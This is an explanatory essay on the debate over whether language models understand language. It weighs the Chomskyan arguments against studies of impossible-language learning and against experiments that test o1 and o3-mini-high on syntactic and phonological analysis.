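# Gašper Beguš on whether language models understand language, and the Chomskyan case against it

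## The theoretical case that language models cannot explain language

Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how well large language models (LLMs) can analyze language. An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions. Beguš holds that the strongest recent models have what he calls metalinguistic ability, meaning that they can use language and also analyze it formally, as linguists do. Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert* contrasted his findings with a view from *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 8, 2023, by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the past seventy years, and Roberts are professors of linguistics, and Watumull was then a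 director of artificial intelligence at a science and technology company. The three argued that programs like ChatGPT match statistical patterns and cannot explain language.

The dispute involves four questions: whether language models use language well, whether they can analyze it, whether they understand it, and whether they show how humans learn it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Most people speak their language fluently but could not diagram a sentence, and a machine might do both while learning language in a way no child does.

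### Prediction, grammar and the argument from scarce data

An LLM learns to predict text without being taught grammar. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, to make the token that actually follows more probable. As Piantadosi (2024) explains in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a typical model is trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets a word far back in the text influence the prediction.

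Chomsky has described grammar since the 1950s as a finite system of rules that generates an unlimited number of sentences and gives each one a structure. His best-known example, from 1957, is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accept as grammatical although it makes no sense. The simple statistical models of that time could not distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely rare ones. The rules of grammar also apply to phrases, not to positions in a string of words. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the "is" of the main clause. Moving the first "is" would give the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

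The argument from scarce data, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus, builds on such cases. Children hear a limited sample of speech that fits many grammars, including some with rules about word position. Yet they settle on the right grammar quickly and without lessons, so something in the child must rule out the alternatives. Chomsky hypothesizes that humans are born with a universal grammar, an endowment specific to language that limits which languages they can learn.

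Critics mostly dispute the claim that the bias must be language-specific. Every learner needs some bias, since more than one grammar fits any finite sample, but the bias could be general and also help with other tasks. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the use of language models in linguistics and cite two experiments on this question. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned the rule about position. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule about phrases.

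### The essay of March 2023

Chomsky and colleagues grant that chatbots are useful in some narrow domains, such as programming. Their case against chatbots rests on a distinction between description, prediction and explanation. Saying that a dropped apple is falling describes an event, and saying beforehand that it will fall predicts one. An explanation adds what would happen in other cases (any such object would fall) and a cause, such as gravity, so it also covers what could not happen. Chomsky and colleagues write that machine learning only describes and predicts. They call successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", and cite the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists seek powerful and improbable theories rather than probable ones.

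They then contrast the child with the machine. A child builds a grammar unconsciously from "minuscule data", while ChatGPT extrapolates from "hundreds of terabytes". Even Piantadosi, who thinks that LLMs refute Chomsky's whole approach, puts their training data at a few thousand times a child's or more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that this gap may save universal grammar, since the models learned grammar without it but needed far more words than a child does. The gap is probably smaller for grammar alone. Piantadosi cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that models trained on 10 to 100 million words already encode most syntactic and semantic features, and that they seem to learn other things, such as knowledge of the world, from the rest of their training.

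Chomsky and colleagues also claim that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", much as they can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. This claim has prompted the most experiments. An impossible language is an invented one with rules that no human language uses, and Chomsky thinks children could not learn it normally. A model that learns both kinds of language equally well cannot explain why human languages have the form they do. In a message to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky wrote that you cannot go to a physics conference and present a theory that covers every law of nature just by saying "Anything goes".

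Chomsky and colleagues conclude from this that correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". This is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a list of ChatGPT's defects in early 2023 is not enough to support it.

Futrell and Mahowald think that arguments of this type rely on a bad inference, which they call the String Statistics Strawman: because language is a system of structures and LLMs learn statistics from strings of words, LLMs cannot have the structures. But a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, with a probability for each rule. Children also receive only a stream of sound, without tree diagrams. Whether a particular LLM has learned hierarchical structure is an empirical question, and Futrell and Mahowald point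 to studies that found such structure inside models and intervened on it to test its effect on the output. They concede that the models' implicit analyses can be wrong and do not always generalize as people's do.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay gives an example from grammar. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking. Without "Bill", the sentence means that other people cannot talk to John, because he is too stubborn to be reasoned with. Chomsky and colleagues describe how a pattern-matcher might miss this. "John ate an apple" and "John ate" suggest that a missing object stands for something or other. By analogy, "John is too stubborn to talk to" would mean that John refuses to talk to someone or other. They write that a program "may well" predict this wrong reading, because it cannot explain the rules of English syntax.

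Their own theory suggests that a language model's inability to explain the rules of syntax is a poor reason to expect it to misread the sentence. They describe a child's grammar as unconscious, so a child who understands the sentence cannot explain its syntax, and neither can most adults.

Chomsky and colleagues report no test of the sentence on any model. Their only transcript is a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or make it fit for human life. ChatGPT's answers set out considerations on both sides and disclaimed any personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues took this as a sign of "moral indifference born of unintelligence". The conversation has no bearing on syntax, and it is weak evidence even about moral reasoning, since they say themselves that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions.

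The same morning, a user named justkevin ran the missing test and posted the result on the discussion site MetaFilter, in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). Asked what the phrase meant, ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that it is difficult or impossible to communicate with him. This is the correct reading, contrary to the prediction, and the model could not have picked it up from an essay published hours earlier. Still, it was one run on one sentence, and the word "stubborn" might have been enough to suggest the answer. A proper test would pair the sentence with the version ending in "Bill" and repeat the comparison across many adjectives and verbs. Piantadosi also says that current models get the sentence right, though he gives no details of a test.

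### Which claims an experiment could refute

The essay makes at least three testable claims about LLMs: they misread sentences that depart from a familiar pattern, they cannot explain the rules of syntax, and they learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Beguš's experiments concern the second claim. In them, OpenAI's o1 model produced analyses that Quanta Magazine compared to a graduate student's.

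No experiment could refute the claim that explanation is "the mark of true intelligence", or that prediction without it is pseudoscience. Those are proposals about what the words should mean, and one can only argue about them. Piantadosi does so with a physicist who wonders whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to distance squared. The physicist writes a single equation that contains both laws:

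F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

The next step is to find the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 1 favors the law with plain distance and a value near 0 favors the law with distance squared, so fitting the parameter is also choosing a theory. On this view, training an LLM does the same over an enormous space of possible theories and finds one that makes the text probable. A follower of Chomsky can answer that the physicist understood both laws before fitting α, whereas nobody can simply read a theory off billions of parameters. Piantadosi accepts that finding out what the parameters mean takes further scientific work, and he compares the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why.

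The word "explain" is ambiguous in this exchange. A model may explain language by stating its rules on request, as a linguist does. Or scientists may use the model as an explanation of human language, because it shows how a learner can get from data to grammar. An LLM might do well as a linguist and still be useless as a theory of the human mind. Chomsky's "Anything goes" complaint and the experiments on impossible languages both concern LLMs as theories.

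### Experiments on impossible languages

When the essay appeared, there was little evidence to test the claim against. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, note that the essay's passage on "equal facility" linked to their own 2020 paper. In that study they trained recurrent networks on unnatural text, such as partly reversed sentences, and the networks still learned to match verbs to singular or plural subjects accurately. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found no other experiment cited for the claim in the writings of Chomsky and his allies. Chomsky repeated the claim in a 2023 podcast interview, saying that this property of the models "can't be modified".

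Kallini and colleagues ran the first large test. They altered every sentence in a corpus of English text by a fixed procedure and trained GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch on each version. They used twelve altered languages and three controls, and trained the model five times on each. Some procedures shuffled the words of a sentence, either at random or by a set scheme. Others reversed all or part of it. A third group used counting, and these languages were the closest to what linguists mean by an impossible language. In the control language, a marker for singular or plural came directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy books", where S stands for singular. In the counting languages, the marker came four words or four tokens later. Andrea Moro, a linguist on Chomsky's side of the debate, defines an impossible language as one in which position in the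 linear sequence fixes the dependencies between words.

Their main measure was perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. If a model gives the actual next word a probability p, the surprisal of that word is −log₂ p, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. Each control ended up with lower perplexity than its altered versions, and clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Random shuffles had the highest perplexity. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs. The researchers also tested predictions of the marker alone, and the control model was better at predicting where it belonged. The counting models learned their rule too, but less well. When the researchers swapped internal states between sentences with singular and plural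 subjects, they found that all the models tracked agreement in the same way, but the control model began doing so earlier in training.

So the claim of "equal facility" was wrong for GPT-2 small on these languages. It is unclear how much this proves, because the largest gaps came from the languages least relevant to Chomsky's hypothesis. Bowers and Mitchell object that the hard languages were just more complex or random, and that the hardest had no word order to learn. They are clearly right about the random shuffles. Shuffling ten different words can add up to about 22 bits of randomness to a sentence, which no learner could predict. Their objection is less convincing for reversal. A sentence has the same probability whether it is calculated from left to right or from right to left, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on English and reversed English, and any difference must come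 from the learner. Bowers and Mitchell also write that only two of the impossible languages were harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that all of them were.

The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. As the title of his article states, the study does not compare impossible languages with "constituency-based ones", whose rules refer to phrases. In the control for the counting experiment, the marker comes directly after the verb, which is also a fixed distance from it, namely zero. A model can learn this rule without learning anything about phrases, so the result may show only that short distances are easier to learn than long ones. Kallini and colleagues themselves suspect that English had an advantage because of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together.

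Later studies moved beyond English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) compared real and impossible languages across several language families. They tested whether models learn each real language better than altered versions of it. They also tested whether models learn all real languages better than all impossible ones, and found that they do not.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a negative answer to both. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and altered each language in six ways, which made 54 pairs of a real language and an impossible one. The real language was easier to learn on average in 28 pairs, almost exactly the number expected by chance (p = 0.892). Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences, or exchanging the first and third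 words, did not in seven of the nine. Differences between languages were also much larger than the effect of the alterations. Real Russian and real Italian were harder for the model than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

Full reversal is a debatable case of impossibility, since mirror-image English keeps its phrases intact, but leaving it out changes little. The real language then wins 26 of 45 pairs. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of total computing time at roughly an hour per run, which is consistent with a single run for each dataset, while the 2024 study used five. Counting wins also ignores their size, and many of the paired curves nearly coincide. The team split text into tokens differently from the earlier study and left out its warm-up phase, and they admit that such choices could reverse the results. They reply that a measure of what is learnable should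 not depend on technical settings. That is fair, but it is also a reason to doubt any conclusion drawn from these curves, including the conclusion that LLMs have no human-like bias.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (February 2026) shows the same instability. It started from the hypothesis that GPT-2 small would learn possible and impossible languages equally well. Instead, the model's final loss (average surprisal on a different scale, where lower is better) was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 for reversed text. Each condition was run only once, so these figures allow no statistical inference. Kallini and colleagues found almost no gap between reversed text and the control, and the much larger gap here suggests that much depends on the set-up.

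The GPT-2 studies all use a small model that is now seven years old, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to state-of-the-art models. Together, the studies refute the essay's unqualified claim that such programs learn both kinds of language equally easily, because at least some models in some conditions do not, but they do not establish that LLMs share the human preference for human-like languages.

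The comparison also needs evidence that people cannot learn impossible languages, and that evidence is mixed. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes one of the earliest tests, from 1993, in which researchers taught Christopher, an exceptionally gifted language learner, both Berber and Epun, an invented language that contained impossible rules. Neither he nor the control participants learned the rules that ignored sentence structure. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. Supporters of universal grammar cite the same study because different brain regions were active for the two kinds of rule. If people can learn impossible rules by some other route, then a model's ability to learn them does not show that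 it differs from people. Futrell and Mahowald would therefore drop the pass-or-fail test and ask which biases make a learner good at human language. In their view, the success of LLMs is compatible with inborn biases, including some specific to language, but counts against the idea that these must be narrowly linguistic and absolute.

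## Beguš's experiments on whether models can analyze language

Chomsky and colleagues wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT cannot explain the rules of English syntax. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025), in *Large Linguistic Models*, gave four LLMs exercises like those linguistics students do, such as diagramming a sentence or working out the sound pattern of an unfamiliar language. Maksymilian Dąbkowski had recently received his doctorate in linguistics at Berkeley, and Ryan Rhodes is at Rutgers University. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, but the three had posted a version in 2023 and changed both the method and the claim before publication.

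In the August 2023 version, the researchers presented selected examples of output and judged GPT-4 "largely capable" of simple analyses. Selected examples can show that a model sometimes gets an analysis right, but not how often. For the 2025 version, the researchers gave every model the same set of new items, and graders marked all the answers. GPT-4 did badly, and in one task it analyzed only 6 of 30 sentences correctly. Those six would still have been enough for a paper based on selected examples. The claim that LLMs can analyze language now rests mostly on o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

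### The 2025 test

The test had four tasks with 30 items each. Three used English sentences and dealt with ambiguity, recursion (embedding a phrase inside another of the same type) and movement (displacing a word or phrase from its original position). The fourth was about phonology, the study of sound patterns, and used 30 small invented languages. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1-preview (an early release of o1), and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Only o1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering.

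The recursion task had four parts, phonology three, ambiguity two and movement one. Three graduate students in linguistics independently marked each part of each answer right or wrong, and the majority decision counted. Across the ten parts, with 30 items per task and four models, the students gave 3,600 grades.

The models differed most on the four parts below. Each score is the share of the 30 items that a model got right, so 0.63 means 19 items.

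| What the model had to produce | o1-preview | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| A tree for a recursive sentence | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| A tree that shows movement | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| The environment of a sound rule | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

### Two trees for one sentence

A syntactic tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Since the models produce text, they had to write their trees as code for LaTeX, a typesetting program. They were also prompted to assume X-bar theory, a standard account of phrase structure in which every phrase has a central word, or head.

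One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out." Dąbkowski and Beguš, in *Large language models and linguistic recursion*, a poster on the same experiments, reproduce the two trees that o1 drew for it. Written with brackets, and without most of the labels, they look like this:

- Eliza wanted [ [her cast] [out] ]
- Eliza wanted [ [her] [cast out] ]

In both trees, "wanted" takes a small clause (a clause without a tensed verb). In the first tree, "her" is a determiner (the class of words that includes "the"), "cast" is a noun and "out" is an adjective, so Eliza wants a plaster cast removed. In the second, "her" is a noun phrase by itself and "cast out" is a verb phrase, so Eliza wants another woman expelled.

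GPT-4 also answered that the sentence was ambiguous, but its two readings were that Eliza wanted someone to be cast out and that Eliza wanted to cast someone out. Neither reading involved a plaster cast. Its trees contained non-standard labels, and one tree left out the word "cast". Llama also treated "cast" as a verb, in both of its trees, and it labeled "Eliza wanted" as a verb.

These answers show that detecting an ambiguity meant little. Every sentence in this task was ambiguous, so a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score, and all four models came close to that. GPT-4 could get credit for calling the Eliza sentence ambiguous without finding its second meaning. The trees are much better evidence, because a model has to know both readings to draw a tree for each.

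On these trees, however, the statistical evidence for o1's lead is mixed. o1 did significantly better than the average of the other three models (p = 0.007). But after Beguš and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, its advantage over each single model was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.053 against GPT-4, 0.069 against Llama and 0.22 against GPT-3.5). A lead of at least nine sentences out of 30 is probably real, but confirming it would take a larger test. In the other three rows of the table, o1 did significantly better than every other model.

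Tom McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale who had no part in the study, told Quanta Magazine that o1's handling of ambiguity particularly surprised him. He said people use common sense to rule out unlikely readings, and computers have trouble acquiring that much common sense. One test sentence was "Rowan fed his pet chicken", which can mean that Rowan fed a chicken he keeps as a pet or that he fed chicken meat to his pet. The o1 model drew a correct syntactic tree for each meaning.

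### Recursion and movement

The sentence "Jane said that the sky is blue" contains a smaller sentence, "the sky is blue", and can itself be part of a larger one, such as "Omar heard that Jane said that the sky is blue". The grammar sets no limit on this embedding. Chomsky regards this property, called recursion, as a defining feature of human language because it makes the number of possible sentences unlimited.

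Recursion is hardest to follow when the inner phrase sits in the middle of the outer one, which linguists call center embedding. In "the cat the dog bit died", the reader has to keep "the cat" in mind until its verb, "died". Most people find sentences with two levels of center embedding ill-formed, even though these sentences follow the rules of grammar.

For each sentence, the models had to determine whether it was recursive, identify the type of recursion, draw a tree and add another layer of the same type. Given "Unidentified flying objects may have conflicting characteristics", o1 analyzed "flying" as modifying "objects" and "unidentified" as modifying "flying objects". It then extended the phrase to "unidentified recently sighted flying objects".

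A harder item had two levels of center embedding. With brackets added, the sentence and o1's extension of it are:

- The worldview [that the prose [Nietzsche wrote] expressed] was unprecedented.
- The worldview [that the prose [that the philosopher [Nietzsche admired] wrote] expressed] was unprecedented.

Though almost unreadable, the second sentence is grammatical. It means that Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, the prose expressed the worldview, and the worldview was unprecedented. To produce the sentence, o1 had to match four subjects with four verbs in reverse order.

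Another extension, which Quanta Magazine reports as a success, is less impressive. The original sentence was "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", and o1 inserted "who lived in lands we cherish" after "revere". The new clause and "we revere" both describe the ancients, so neither is inside the other. The sentence becomes one level deeper because "we cherish" is inside the new clause, but it comes at the end of that clause, so it is not center-embedded.

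The easier parts of the recursion task, naming the type of recursion and adding a layer, did little to separate the models. Naming the type was close to a multiple-choice question because the prompt listed as examples the same four types that the test sentences contained. The four models scored between 0.53 and 1.0 on these two parts, and o1 was not significantly better than GPT-4 or Llama at either, though it had a clear advantage in drawing trees.

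Detection was again uninformative. Every sentence in the task was recursive, so a model could get a perfect score either by recognizing recursion or by always answering yes. The three older models answered yes every time. o1 wrongly called 3 of the 30 sentences non-recursive, which Beguš and colleagues connect with earlier observations that a chain of thought can make a model worse at some tasks.

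In the movement task, the models were asked only to draw a tree. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" asks about the time of arriving, not the time of thinking. Many syntacticians therefore think "when" starts out next to "arrive" and moves to the front. They mark the place it left with a t, for trace. In its tree, o1 put a trace after "arrive" and another at the start of the embedded clause, where "when" stops on its way to the front, according to the theory. GPT-3.5 drew a very schematic tree with no movement, GPT-4 added a second "think she" at the end of the sentence, and Llama scrambled the word order.

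Two choices made this task easier. Linguists usually draw arrows from the trace to the new position, but the prompt excluded arrows because the models' code for them rarely worked in pilot tests. The graders also checked only one type of movement in each sentence, so o1's score of 0.93 is the share of trees in which it got that movement right. Some of those trees may contain other mistakes.

### The language in which fricatives double

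A phonological rule states which sounds change, what they become, and the environment in which they change, meaning the sounds next to them. Linguists write this as A → B / C _ D, which means that A becomes B between C and D. For each of the 30 invented languages, Beguš and colleagues gave the models 40 made-up words and asked them to state one rule in this format, as generally as possible. They put a space between the letters of each word because a pilot study had shown that this improved the models' performance. The spaces make a model more likely to process each letter as a separate token.

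One language had a rule about fricatives, which are consonants such as f, v, s and z that a speaker makes by forcing air through a narrow gap. Its words included:

- *affo*, *uvvilis*, *pozzija*, *amessi* and *voluʒʒip*, with a doubled fricative (ʒ is the middle consonant of "vision")
- *hao*, *kurx* and *ahtapo*, with only single ones

In the words with doubled fricatives, the doubled sound always has a vowel on both sides. The h of *hao* has no vowel before it, the x of *kurx* has none after it, and the h of *ahtapo* stands before a consonant. Even within *uvvilis*, the v between two vowels is doubled and the s at the end is not. The answer from o1 was that fricatives become long between vowels, which it wrote as:

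[+fricative] → [+long] / V _ V

Llama answered that consonants double before a vowel. *Hao* and *voluʒʒip* are counterexamples, since each starts with a single consonant followed by a vowel. It is unclear whether Llama meant all consonants or only fricatives, but the rule is wrong either way, since h and v are both fricatives.

GPT-4 wrote that fricatives double before an unstressed vowel. *Hao* and *voluʒʒip* contradict this rule too, unless their first vowels are stressed. The rule would fit all the words quoted here if every word were stressed on its first vowel, but the list did not mark stress, so GPT-4 had no evidence for that assumption, and o1's rule works without it. The graders marked GPT-4's rule wrong. GPT-3.5 did not notice the doubling and listed seven separate changes, one of which turned velar fricatives into velar fricatives.

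The prompt revealed part of the solution by listing the sounds to focus on. For this language, it listed twelve fricatives, first single and then doubled, so a model could guess from the list alone that single fricatives become double ones. This probably explains why GPT-4, Llama and o1 all scored about 0.68 on naming the sound that changes and the sound that results. To find the environment where the change happens, a model had to compare the words. o1 correctly identified the environment in 19 languages, and none of the other models did so in more than four.

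### Memory, rare sentences and extra time

Beguš and colleagues argue that o1 could not have answered the phonology items from memory, because they made up the words without reference to any natural language. A few of the rules were also "unnatural" ones that linguists rarely describe. One of these rules, which o1 also found, turned consonants such as t into their voiced counterparts, such as d, at the end of a word. The opposite change is common in real languages.

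This means the models could not have memorized the words, though memorized rules may still have helped them. Most of the 30 languages followed natural rules, and a model trained on phonology textbooks might guess the rule from the list of sounds in the prompt. But if that were easy, GPT-4 and Llama should have done better than four out of 30. Beguš and colleagues have since published their items together with the models' answers, so a fair test of newer models will need new items.

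They argue similarly about center embedding. Center-embedded sentences are very rare in ordinary text, so a model that can build them has probably learned something about grammatical structure beyond which words tend to occur together. LLMs do train on linguistics textbooks that discuss center embedding, but no textbook contains the Nietzsche sentence, and o1 still had to put each new word in the right place. Beguš and colleagues add that o1 did this without an explicit request. This is only partly true, because the prompt asked for another layer of the same type of recursion, though it never mentioned center embedding.

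They suggest that o1 did so much better because of its chain of thought, which lets it break a problem into parts and use its earlier output in later steps. They call this speculation, and their experiment could not test it because o1 also differs from the other models in other ways. A direct test would give one model the same items with and without chain of thought.

They also present the result as a challenge to the linguist Roni Katzir. People often misread a center-embedded sentence at first but get it right when they have more time, which suggests that they know the rule and ran short of working memory. Katzir argued in 2023 that "further time and resources are of no use to ChatGPT", because asking it to try again did not improve its answer. o1's performance casts doubt on whether this holds for LLMs in general, but it does not show that Katzir was wrong about the ChatGPT of 2023, which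 was not trained to work through problems step by step. Testing his claim would also require varying how long o1 worked on an item, which no one did.

### The comparison with human experts

Graduate students graded the models' answers, but no human took the test, so nobody knows whether a linguist would have solved more or fewer than 19 of the invented languages. The study therefore did not test the comparison in Quanta Magazine's headline, that AI models analyze language "As Well As a Human Expert", or in the University of California's announcement, where Jason Pohl wrote that chatbots can now analyze sentences "like a trained linguist". The scores do show that o1 was far better than the other three models at the hardest parts of the test. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are also weak evidence of what current LLMs can do.

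The test covered only some areas of linguistics. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, write that such findings do not yet demonstrate metalinguistic ability in morphosyntax, the grammar of word forms and word order.

David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that some linguists have said LLMs are "not really doing language". He said the study "looks like an invalidation of those claims", and he had not expected the phonology results to be so strong. He also said current models have some trouble generalizing because their training only teaches them to predict the next token, but he expects later models to generalize better from less data.

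Whether Mortensen is right depends on what "doing language" means. The results count against the claim that LLMs cannot state grammatical structures and rules. For the English sentences, o1 applied a theory that the prompt had named, which takes skill but no new insight into syntax. The phonology task comes closer to explanation in the sense used by Chomsky and colleagues, who say an explanation must also cover what could not happen. The rule that fricatives double between vowels meets that requirement because it excludes a word like *afo*. The rule doesn't explain why the fricatives double, but a student who solved the same exercise wouldn't explain that either.

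## Experiments in which models fail at linguistic analysis

Murphy, Leivada and four colleagues, including Gary Marcus, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Beguš in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting. They argue that it does not grasp basic sentence structure and that more computing power alone will not fix this. The article appeared in the journal *Biolinguistics* in December 2025. A first version, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, appeared in February 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released o3-mini. Despite that title, they did not test the full o3 model, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by December.

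### What o3-mini-high got wrong

The test consisted of 26 prompts. The model handled the first seven, which included counting the r's in "strawberry" and working out whom a pronoun refers to. It had trouble with the other 19, most of which required it to judge or build sentence structures. Murphy and colleagues first used the chat interface, then ran each prompt three more times through OpenAI's programming interface and found similar accuracy. They give counts without statistical tests and call their report preliminary.

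One item starts from "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", a grammatical sentence in which "dog" is also a verb meaning to follow. Murphy and colleagues replaced "dog" with "glart", an invented word for a group of aliens that also means to please. With brackets, the five-word version is:

- Glarts [glarts glart] glart glarts.

"Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" means that glarts whom other glarts please also please glarts. The researchers then added a sixth word, which has no role in the sentence: "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The model called this grammatical. It also accepted a version with three extra words at the end.

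Another item tested center embedding. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" has three subjects (the doctor, the nurse and the hospital) but only two verbs. The model accepted it and added a second "met" when asked for a tree. It also accepted two comparisons that make no literal sense, "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" and "More women have finished university than he has".

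The model also had trouble breaking grammatical rules on purpose. When asked for a sentence that was ungrammatical "with no room for ambiguity", it wrote one that was surreal but grammatical. It produced no clear violation in the first three of six such prompts and succeeded in the last three, after the researchers had pointed out its mistakes. It never managed to write two sentences in which the grammar of the first caused a different violation in the second. In another task, it had to replace the function words (such as "the" and "of") in three sentences with invented words that did not rhyme, but it used both "flim" and "krim".

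When the model had to judge a list of sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but also three of the five grammatical ones. For a second list, the researchers asked it to use four grades of acceptability. Linguists had described ten of these sentences as partly acceptable, such as "The salmon was fast and delicious", where the salmon is first an animal and then a meal. The model put only one of the ten in the right category, although the researchers also gave it credit for two that it rejected with reasonable explanations.

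### Disputed judgments

Some of these failures depend on judgments that other linguists would dispute. In response to one prompt, the model offered "Who did who see?" as an ungrammatical sentence. Murphy and colleagues counted this answer as a failure because they consider the sentence a common type of question, but many syntacticians would mark it as ungrammatical. When a question asks about both the subject and the object, English normally puts the subject first, as in "Who saw who?", and Chomsky described a ban on the other order in 1973. Murphy and colleagues concede that the model had a valid point about such questions, but fault it for ignoring other readings.

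The three grammatical sentences that the model rejected are also a mixed group. One was "John likes Mary's picture of himself". In textbook accounts, "himself" must refer to someone inside the phrase "Mary's picture of himself", and the only candidate is Mary. The model's explanation for rejecting it was that John was "too far removed", which is close to the textbook answer, though experiments have found that many English speakers take "himself" to mean John. Another was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as the pet or robot that Murphy and colleagues suggest.

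The remaining rejection was a clear mistake. The sentence began with "We think that" and went on "they expected that pictures of each other would be in the room", where "each other" can easily refer to "they".

Murphy and colleagues also marked down an explanation that seems reasonable. The model accepted "Jimmy expected Saul to win himself" and took it to mean that Saul would win on his own. The researchers call this incorrect and propose that Saul might win a painting of himself. The model's reading is at least as natural. Its answers about glarts and rhymes are still wrong, but with five grammatical sentences in the list, one or two disputed judgments change the score a lot.

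### Sentences that fool people too

The doctor sentence closely resembles a famous example in psycholinguistics, "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack", which Lyn Frazier discussed in 1985 and credited to Janet Fodor. That example lacks a verb, but many English speakers do not notice. Edward Gibson and James Thomas tested sentences of this type in 1999, and people rated those missing the second of their three verbs no worse than complete ones. The usual explanation is that readers lose track of one of the subjects before they reach the end. German readers, who often have to wait for a verb at the end of a clause, noticed the missing verb in experiments that Shravan Vasishth and colleagues published in 2010.

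The comparisons are also a known illusion, which linguists have discussed since the 1980s, and Murphy and colleagues themselves call one of them a "comparative illusion". "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one asks what it compares. Alexis Wellwood and colleagues found in 2018 that people rate such sentences higher when the sentences describe something a person can do repeatedly. Readers may take them to compare numbers of events, such as trips to Russia. The Beijing sentence can be reinterpreted in the same way. The sentence about finishing university is harder to reinterpret, because most people do that at most once or twice, so the model's acceptance of it is harder to explain as a human-like mistake.

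Errors that people also make cannot show that a model lacks human-like grammar, just as nobody concludes from the missing-verb illusion that English speakers have no grammar. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human scores for their prompts, so they cannot say how far the model falls short of people. Futrell and Mahowald add that explicit questions of this kind would confuse many people. They also suggest that a model may use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write ordinary text, in which case wrong answers reveal little about the grammar behind its writing.

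The illusions are a weaker defense of the model when it is compared with linguists. A linguist who had time to match subjects with verbs would notice the missing verb, and o3-mini-high had time to do the same. Its mistake therefore counts against the claim that reasoning models analyze sentences like experts, though it is little evidence about whether their grammar resembles an ordinary speaker's.

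### Why the two studies differ

Beguš and colleagues gave their models English sentences that had a structure to find, whereas Murphy and colleagues often asked whether there was a structure at all. A model that treats every sentence as well-formed would do well on the first task and badly on the second.

The yes-or-no questions in the two studies have opposite flaws. The right answer was always yes in Beguš's ambiguity and recursion tasks, and always no in Murphy's five consecutive questions about glarts, comparisons and the doctor. Three of Murphy's co-authors had reported in 2023 that earlier models tended to answer yes to questions about grammaticality. That tendency cannot explain the model's errors on the list of 16 sentences, though, because there it said no too often. The prompt for that list asked it to explain which rules each sentence did or did not violate, which may have encouraged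 it to look for violations. A fairer test would give the same model an equal mix of good and bad sentences in both formats.

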